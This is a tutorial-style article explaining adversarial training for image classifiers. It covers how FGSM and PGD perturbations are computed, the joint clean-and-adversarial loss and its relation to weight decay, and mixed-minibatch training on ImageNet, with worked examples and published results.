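# Adversarial Training with Clean and Perturbed Examples: Joint Training, Ensemble Adversarial Training and Virtual Adversarial Training

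## Adversarial examples and how they are computed

In adversarial training, a classifier learns from inputs that have been altered slightly to make it misclassify them. Joint training mixes these with unaltered inputs. Ensemble adversarial training uses other models to compute some of the alterations. Virtual adversarial training needs no labels and penalises the model when a small change to an input changes its output. All three methods need a quick way to find such changes, because training repeats the search for every batch of data.

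The weakness is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed it in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong answer. The image classifier AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction were still misclassified, so the effect does not depend on feeding exact pixel values to the model.

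### Outputs, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, known as logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The $K$ probabilities together are the model's output distribution, and the class with the largest one is its prediction. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the distribution fits the true label $y$:

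$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.1 a loss of about 2.3.

Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this loss on fixed data, whereas an attack adjusts the input and keeps $\theta$ fixed. To do this, it mainly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which contains one number per pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradients used in ordinary training.

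Virtual adversarial training has no label to put into the loss, so it compares two output distributions instead. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.23 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.31. If $p$ puts all its weight on the true class $y$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ reduces to the cross-entropy, $-\log q_y$.

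### The perturbation budget

A clean example is an unmodified input $x$ from the dataset. An adversarial example is $x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ is chosen to raise the model's loss while its size stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. Many formal definitions also require the model to get the perturbed input wrong, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) counts the output of any procedure that aims for a near-worst-case perturbation, even if the model still gets it right. This broader definition suits training, where every perturbed input goes into the batch whether or not it causes an error.

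Two norms measure size in most of the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An L-infinity bound of $\varepsilon$ lets an attack change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. An L2 bound limits the total length of the change, which the attack can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. The same bound therefore allows very different changes in the two norms. On MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. Yet Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that L2 perturbations of length 4.5 could already confuse a person.

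The pixel scale matters just as much. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1 and others use integers from 0 to 255, so dividing a budget on the second scale by 255 converts it to the first. Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about a tenth of the MNIST budget. Preprocessing can create yet another scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attacked the network GoogLeNet with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, that step is about 0.004.

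The budget also has a sensible upper limit. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that on the 0-to-1 scale, a change of more than 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. They were objecting to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs nothing beyond a dot product. Take a linear unit with $n$ weights $w$. After a perturbation its output is

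$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta$$

Under an L-infinity budget, the largest increase comes from moving each input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Input $i$ then adds $\varepsilon |w_i|$. If the weights have average size $m$, the total is

$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

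As the number of inputs $n$ grows, the largest change to any single input stays at $\varepsilon$, but the change in output increases, provided the weights do not shrink proportionally.

Suppose a linear model tells two kinds of MNIST digit apart, with weights of average size 0.05, and take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. An attack can move the output by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the output for a clean image is 2, the logistic function gives the correct digit a probability of 88%. The attack can lower the output to −1.92, which reduces that probability to 13%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because contributions with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.05, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, 28 times smaller than the attack's. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw on MNIST. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1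 left digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right, while adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close to linear because designers choose components, such as rectified linear units, that make them easier to optimise by keeping them nearly linear. They tested an attack based on a linear approximation (set out below) on MNIST. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

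They also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks all resemble a linear classifier fit to the same data, a perturbation aligned with that classifier's weights should mislead them all in the same way. When a maxout network and a plain softmax classifier both erred on an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred.

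A linear attack's success is evidence that the linear approximation is good enough to exploit, but it doesn't show that linearity causes the vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested an entirely linear toy network that had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, the internal directions for different classes overlapped (a condition called superposition), and attacks succeeded and closely followed the overlaps. Transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their internal geometries converged.

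The fit is looser in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 at the tightest bottleneck and 0.16 with as many dimensions as classes. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest it may be the primary cause, partly because adversarial training altered the amount of superposition in a standard image network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes that effect to the loss of brittle features, which predict well on clean data but fail under small changes. Without them, a robustly trained network has fewer features to pack in. The origin of adversarial examples remains an open question, but the linear argument still explains why gradient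 attacks work with little computation.

### The attacks

For a nonlinear model, the attack replaces the loss by its linear approximation around the clean input, $L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. The gradient now plays the part of the weight vector, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

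The fast gradient sign method is a single-step attack because it computes only one gradient. For logistic regression, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation in the L-infinity box. Under an L2 constraint, the corresponding step is $\varepsilon \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$, which is the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$.

FGSM pushes away from the true class without choosing where to go. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that often yields dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely-class method of Kurakin and colleagues aims instead for the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_k p_k$. Its one-step version is

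$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class. The formula does not use the true label.

A linear approximation is only reliable near the point where one makes it, so an obvious improvement is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method:

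$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

After each step, clipping brings every pixel back within $\varepsilon$ of its clean value and within the valid range. They used $\alpha = 1$ on the 0-to-255 scale and $\min(\varepsilon + 4, 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which comes to 20 steps for $\varepsilon = 16$. The iterative least-likely-class method applies the same loop to the other formula:

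$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

The choice of target makes a surprising difference. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78.3% accuracy on clean images. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the basic iterative method reduced its accuracy to 25.9%, while the iterative least-likely-class method reduced it to 0.7%.

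Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, begins at a random point inside the budget instead of at the clean image:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $u$ is random noise within the budget and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects onto the nearest allowed point. For the L-infinity norm, projection is the same clipping as before, so the main change is the random start. Random starts also let an attacker repeat the search from different points and keep the result that is worst for the model. Training used 7 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST.

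### What the attacker has access to

All these formulas need the model's gradient. A white-box attacker can compute it because, by NIST's definition, they know the whole system, including any defence. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box attacks test a model against the worst-case attacker.

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a source model and then applies it to a different target. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) formalised the attacker as someone who knows the target's architecture and training procedure but not its parameters or the random choices made in training, and who therefore trains a local substitute. The attack's strength depends heavily on the source model. Mądry and colleagues ran 7-step PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with perturbations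 computed on the network itself, to 64.2% with perturbations from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% with perturbations from a version trained only on clean images.

Query attacks work by sending inputs to the target model and reading its outputs, so they need no substitute model. If the outputs include confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one pixel value at a time and measuring the difference in the scores. That takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a full gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) names ZOO, which uses such finite differences, as one of the best-known query attacks, and Square Attack as one designed to use fewer queries. If the target returns only a label, attacks can still search along the boundary between two classes. "Black-box attack" covers both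 transfer and query attacks, which is a reason to prefer the narrower terms.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each example that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on these perturbed examples. In practice, one runs an attack on each example and then takes an ordinary training step on the result. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neural networks with rectified linear units meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on their observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

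An attack only approximates the inner maximum. It may miss a worse perturbation within the budget, so measured robust accuracy (the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly) is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network above scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers.

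PGD can still fail badly, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When the probability of the true class is almost 1, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, and rounding can make it exactly zero. In one CIFAR-10 defence they examined, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the measurement much more accurate. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which gradients stop pointing to damaging perturbations that do exist. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. They tested it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally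 reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. *AttackBench* (2024) also identified implementation faults that kept many gradient attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

As written, the min-max objective replaces every clean example with its adversarial version. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead trained on a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, and Tramèr and colleagues also kept clean examples in every batch.

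## The loss that joins clean and adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues also trained on a mixture of adversarial and clean examples. They found that the mixture acted as a mild regulariser, meaning it helped the network on images outside the training set. But they computed each perturbation with L-BFGS, an optimiser that needs many steps per image, so experiments took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as part of the reason nobody had yet shown that the mixture beat dropout, a common regulariser that switches off random units during training.

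In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues put the much cheaper fast gradient sign method inside the training loss:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean example and the second is the loss on its adversarial version. The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets how much each counts. They used $\alpha = 0.5$, their first guess, in every experiment, and it worked well enough that they did not look for a better value. Losses of this kind are still in use. For example, *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that runs PGD only on selected examples and adds a weighted clean loss over the whole batch.

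Both terms use the same label $y$, so the method relies on the perturbation being too small to change what the image shows. That was reasonable for the MNIST experiments at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and people can easily read the perturbed digits.

### One training step

A single update on a batch of images goes as follows.

1. Run the clean images through the network and backpropagate the loss. One backward pass gives the gradient for the parameters and, if it continues down to the input, the gradient for the pixels.
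2. Move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Run the perturbed images through the network and backpropagate again, this time only to the parameters.
4. Average the two parameter gradients with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and adjust the parameters.

The next batch goes through the same steps with the new parameters, so the adversarial examples always target the current model. Each batch needs roughly one extra forward and backward pass. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, reported that a closely related method took about 70% more time per epoch.

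Step 3 treats the perturbed images as fixed data, although they depend on the parameters through the gradient used to make them. A full derivative of the joint loss would include a term for this dependence. With the fast gradient sign method that term is zero, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. The update therefore doesn't account for how the attack will change when the parameters do. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, such as a rescaled gradient or a small rotation of the input, which let training account for this change. These regularised the network much less, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

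The update ignores the reaction, but this usually doesn't matter if the attack finds the exact worst case. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, proved that under mild conditions the derivative of the worst-case loss equals the derivative with the worst perturbation held fixed almost everywhere. The exceptions are points where several perturbations tie for worst, because a step that lowers the loss for one may raise it for another. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. Their proposed update direction improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with rectified linear units and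 batch normalisation, and they could not explain why.

### The exact case: logistic regression

Because the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, the adversarial loss there has a simple formula. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model give label $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Define the margin as

$$m = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

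The model gives the correct label a probability of $\sigma(m)$, and the cross-entropy loss is $\mathrm{softplus}(-m)$, where $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^{z})$. The gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = -y\,\sigma(-m)\,w$$

Since $\sigma(-m)$ is always positive, the sign of this gradient is $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the adversarial example is $x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Its margin is

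$$y\,(w \cdot x^{\mathrm{adv}} + b) = m - \varepsilon y^2\, w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w) = m - \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $y^2 = 1$. No perturbation within the budget can reduce the margin further. The adversarial loss is therefore

$$L^{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{softplus}\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a slightly different formula, $\mathrm{softplus}\big(y(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w \cdot x - b)\big)$. They took the sign of the gradient to be $-\mathrm{sign}(w)$ for both classes, which is right only for $y = +1$. For $y = -1$, their formula adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to the margin, so the perturbation lowers the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) noticed the missing label and gave the corrected formula in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

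For example, a model with two inputs, $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, gives the input $x = (0.300, 0.324)$ with label $y = +1$ a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.197$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 for the correct label. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack lowers both inputs by 0.1, to $(0.200, 0.224)$. This reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$, to 1.497, and the probability of the correct label to 0.82. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.202. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the joint loss is the average of the two, 0.154.

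For an example with $y = -1$ and the same clean margin, the correct formula gives the same result. The printed formula would raise the margin to 2.897 and give an "adversarial" loss of 0.054, about half the clean loss.

### How it differs from weight decay

The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ looks like L1 weight decay, an older technique that discourages large weights by adding a penalty to the loss:

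$$\mathrm{softplus}(-m) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

Unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty is inside the softplus, so its pull on each weight is $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label under attack. The pull of weight decay is always $\lambda$.

In the example above, the attacked model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.18, so the adversarial penalty pulls each weight towards zero by about 0.018, compared with 0.1 for weight decay with $\lambda = 0.1$. A gradient step on the adversarial loss increases both weights on this example, because fitting the example affects them more than the penalty does, while a step on the weight-decay loss shrinks both. If the clean margin were 6 instead of 2.197, the adversarial pull would drop to about 0.0005, but the pull of weight decay would stay at 0.1.

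Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the adversarial penalty can fade once the model is confidently right, whereas weight decay keeps penalising a model that already has a good margin. They added that the penalty is not guaranteed to fade, and that it makes an underfitting model underfit more. With more than two classes, weight decay is even harsher because it penalises the weights of each class as if a single perturbation could exploit all of them at once, which is usually impossible. In a brief experiment, maxout networks trained well on MNIST with adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left them stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller L1 penalties allowed training but brought no benefit.

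Galloway and colleagues disputed that the penalty fades. They trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, replacing every training image with its adversarial version at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The model fits poorly early in training, so most examples lie where the softplus is nearly linear and the penalty acts at full strength, much like weight decay. The penalty kept shrinking the weights until few were left to update. The final model classified about 96% of clean digits correctly and 71% under the fast gradient sign attack.

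That is a good result against this attack, since 99% of attacked digits were misclassified without any defence in the 2014 experiment. In Galloway and colleagues' tests, L1 weight decay at a similar clean accuracy left a 43% error under attack, compared with 29% for adversarial training. But their adversarially trained model had come to depend on a few pixels, and changing a small number of them reduced its accuracy to chance. L2 weight decay, which penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, withstood that pixel attack reasonably well, though 59% of fast gradient sign attacks still succeeded. Galloway and colleagues preferred it because it protected against a wider range of attacks.

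The 3-versus-7 experiment falls under the exception that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the linear model still misclassified 29% of attacked digits, so it never reached the confident, correct predictions that would switch the penalty off. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) clarify how the penalty behaves when a linear model can succeed. They used the corrected loss and assumed that a linear boundary can separate the classes even after every allowed perturbation. For any constant step size, gradient descent then steers the weights towards the direction with the largest margin under attack, while ordinary training steers them towards the direction with the largest margin on clean data.

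One of their datasets has two points, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, both with label $+1$, and the perturbation budget is 1/4. Ordinary training tends towards weights in the ratio 2:1. Adversarial training tends towards the direction $(1, 0)$, which ignores the second input, because a perturbation of 1/4 can reduce that input to zero at the first point. So although the penalty's effect weakens as the loss approaches zero, it permanently changes which inputs the model uses. But if no linear boundary classifies every perturbed example correctly, larger weights eventually raise the loss, so the weights stay bounded.

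### Deep networks and the gradient penalty

A deep network has no single weight vector, but the same reasoning works approximately with the input gradient in its place. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, started from the linear approximation of the loss. A fast-gradient-sign perturbation then raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of that increase enters the joint loss:

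$$\tilde{L} \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

For small $\varepsilon$, joint training is close to ordinary training with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around each training image. In the worked example, the gradient is $(-0.3, -0.4)$, so the penalty is 0.035 and the approximate joint loss is 0.140, compared with an exact value of 0.154. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss and grows with $\varepsilon$.

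Perturbations with an L2 budget correspond to a penalty on the L2 norm of the gradient, which Drucker and LeCun had proposed in 1991 as "double-backpropagation" to improve generalisation. So there was reason to expect adversarial training to improve clean accuracy, whether or not it protected against attacks, and the two effects need separate evidence.

### Clean accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues used the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, in which the network may not use information about which pixels are neighbours. A maxout network with dropout had a clean test error of 0.94%. Joint training reduced it to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images.

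They then made the network larger, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. The error on clean validation images had become too flat to show when to stop training, so they used the error on adversarial validation images, which was still changing. They then retrained on all 60,000 images for the length of time chosen this way, using five random seeds. Four runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%.

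The average error of 0.782% was the best published for the task, though statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of a pretrained network with dropout. The drop from 0.94% to 0.782% also reflects a larger network and a new stopping rule, so it doesn't measure the effect of the joint loss alone. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% at a fixed network size is a better guide, although the stopping rule may still have contributed.

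Nøkland found a similar gain with a simpler recipe. He trained only on adversarial examples, without dropout, and used a smaller budget of $\varepsilon = 0.08$. A network of rectified linear units reached an error of 0.78%, compared with a published 1.40% for ordinary training. On MNIST, at least, the improvement did not depend on keeping clean examples in the loss. The sign-based perturbation was not essential either. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) lists an error of 0.78% for a maxout network with dropout and an L2 gradient penalty, and 0.84% for the sign version. By the end of 2015, virtual adversarial training (0.64%) and the ladder network (0.61%) had lower errors than any of these.

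The benefit was much less dependable on CIFAR-10. When Nøkland trained a convolutional network on whitened images (a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels), adversarial examples reduced the clean error from 14.5% to 13.6%. With simpler preprocessing, they increased it from 15.7% to 17.1%. On the whitened images, dropout alone beat adversarial training alone, with an error of 13.0%, and combining the two gave the lowest error, 12.6%.

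### Resistance to attack

The effect on attacked images was far larger. Joint training cut the maxout network's error under the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still too confident when attacks succeeded, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

Training on random noise did not provide comparable protection. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between those limits. The attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively. In the two-input model, adding $\pm 0.1$ at random to each input gives four equally likely margins and an average loss of 0.117, barely above the clean loss of 0.105 and far below the 0.202 under attack. Half of these random perturbations make the example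 easier to classify, and one in four matches the attack. For an image with 784 pixels, the chance of matching every sign is only one in $2^{784}$, so training on noise almost never includes the perturbations an attack would use.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transferred between the two networks. Examples computed on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate in the jointly trained one, while examples computed on the jointly trained network caused a 40.9% error rate in the original. Joint training thus also protected the network against perturbations computed on a model that was not used in its training.

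The transfer attack caused slightly more errors in the jointly trained network than the white-box attack did, 19.6% against 17.9%. This is odd, because an attacker with the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one without them. The gap is small, but it suggests that a single gradient step missed damaging perturbations within the budget. If so, 17.9% understates the true error.

Later tests with iterative attacks showed that it could understate it enormously. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, trained networks on the same joint loss with $\alpha = 0.2$. Their budgets were $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and $\varepsilon = 4$ on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. They then measured accuracy under both the fast gradient sign method and PGD:

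| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| MNIST, joint | 99.3% | 94.9% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.1% | 55.2% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 87.6% | 85.3% | 10.4% |

On MNIST, the network reached almost 95% accuracy against the attack used in training but 6% against an iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, it also lost more than five percentage points of clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues saw the same weakness when they trained only on fast-gradient-sign examples with a large budget. Their networks had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on clean images too. With smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that the single step landed near the perturbations PGD found, so it was a reasonable attack to train on.

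## Building mixed minibatches for ImageNet

Before late 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They kept a loss with clean and adversarial terms, but changed the attack, how they composed each batch and how they set the perturbation budget.

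### The algorithm

Starting from random parameters, training repeats four steps until it converges:

1. Draw a minibatch of $m = 32$ images from the training set.
2. Compute adversarial versions of $k = 16$ of them, using the network as it currently stands.
3. Replace those 16 images with their adversarial versions and leave the other 16 clean.
4. Take one training step on the resulting 32 images.

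Fifty machines ran this in parallel, each with its own minibatch, so each update used 1,600 images, half of them adversarial. Each training run took about 150,000 updates.

Each image counts once here, either clean or perturbed, whereas the joint loss of Goodfellow and colleagues counts every image in both forms. The attack adds a forward and a backward pass for half the images, so an update takes roughly 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the batch. Kurakin and colleagues found that it was important to include both kinds of image in each batch, though later researchers normalised the two kinds separately.

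The loss has separate controls for the number of adversarial examples and for their weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}, y_i)\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the 16 clean images have a total weight of 16 and the 16 adversarial images a total weight of 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. Dividing by the sum, 20.8, gives the adversarial images 23% of the weight in the loss. This corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.77$ in the 2014 loss, instead of 0.5. If the clean images have an average loss of 1 and the adversarial images an average loss of 2, the batch loss is 1.23, compared with 1.5 under equal weights. Kurakin and colleagues published no results for other values of $\lambda$.

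They did vary $k$. Huang and colleagues had replaced the whole batch with adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without reducing clean accuracy, but doing so on ImageNet reduced it. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a one-step least-likely-class attack. The second column is based on the assumption that $\lambda$ stayed at 0.3.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Share of the loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
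|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch, with about 4% of the weight in the loss, provided most of the protection without measurably reducing clean accuracy. Increasing the number from 16 to 32 raised adversarial accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16$ by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, so Kurakin and colleagues chose 16.

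### The budget and the starting point

Networks trained with a fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new $\varepsilon$ for every training example. They took the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. About 72% of the draws are below 8, half the maximum, and the average is 5.8. In their earlier paper on printed images, they had kept to $\varepsilon \le 16$ because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

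They gave no figures for the fixed-$\varepsilon$ failure, but others have since seen it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes networks trained on the fast gradient sign method that resist perturbations of the maximum size but fail on smaller ones. This can happen because a single-step attack with fixed $\varepsilon$ always moves each pixel by the full amount (unless its gradient is exactly zero), so the network never trains on anything between the clean image and the fully perturbed one. Drawing $\varepsilon$ at random adds intermediate images, but only along the direction of the step.

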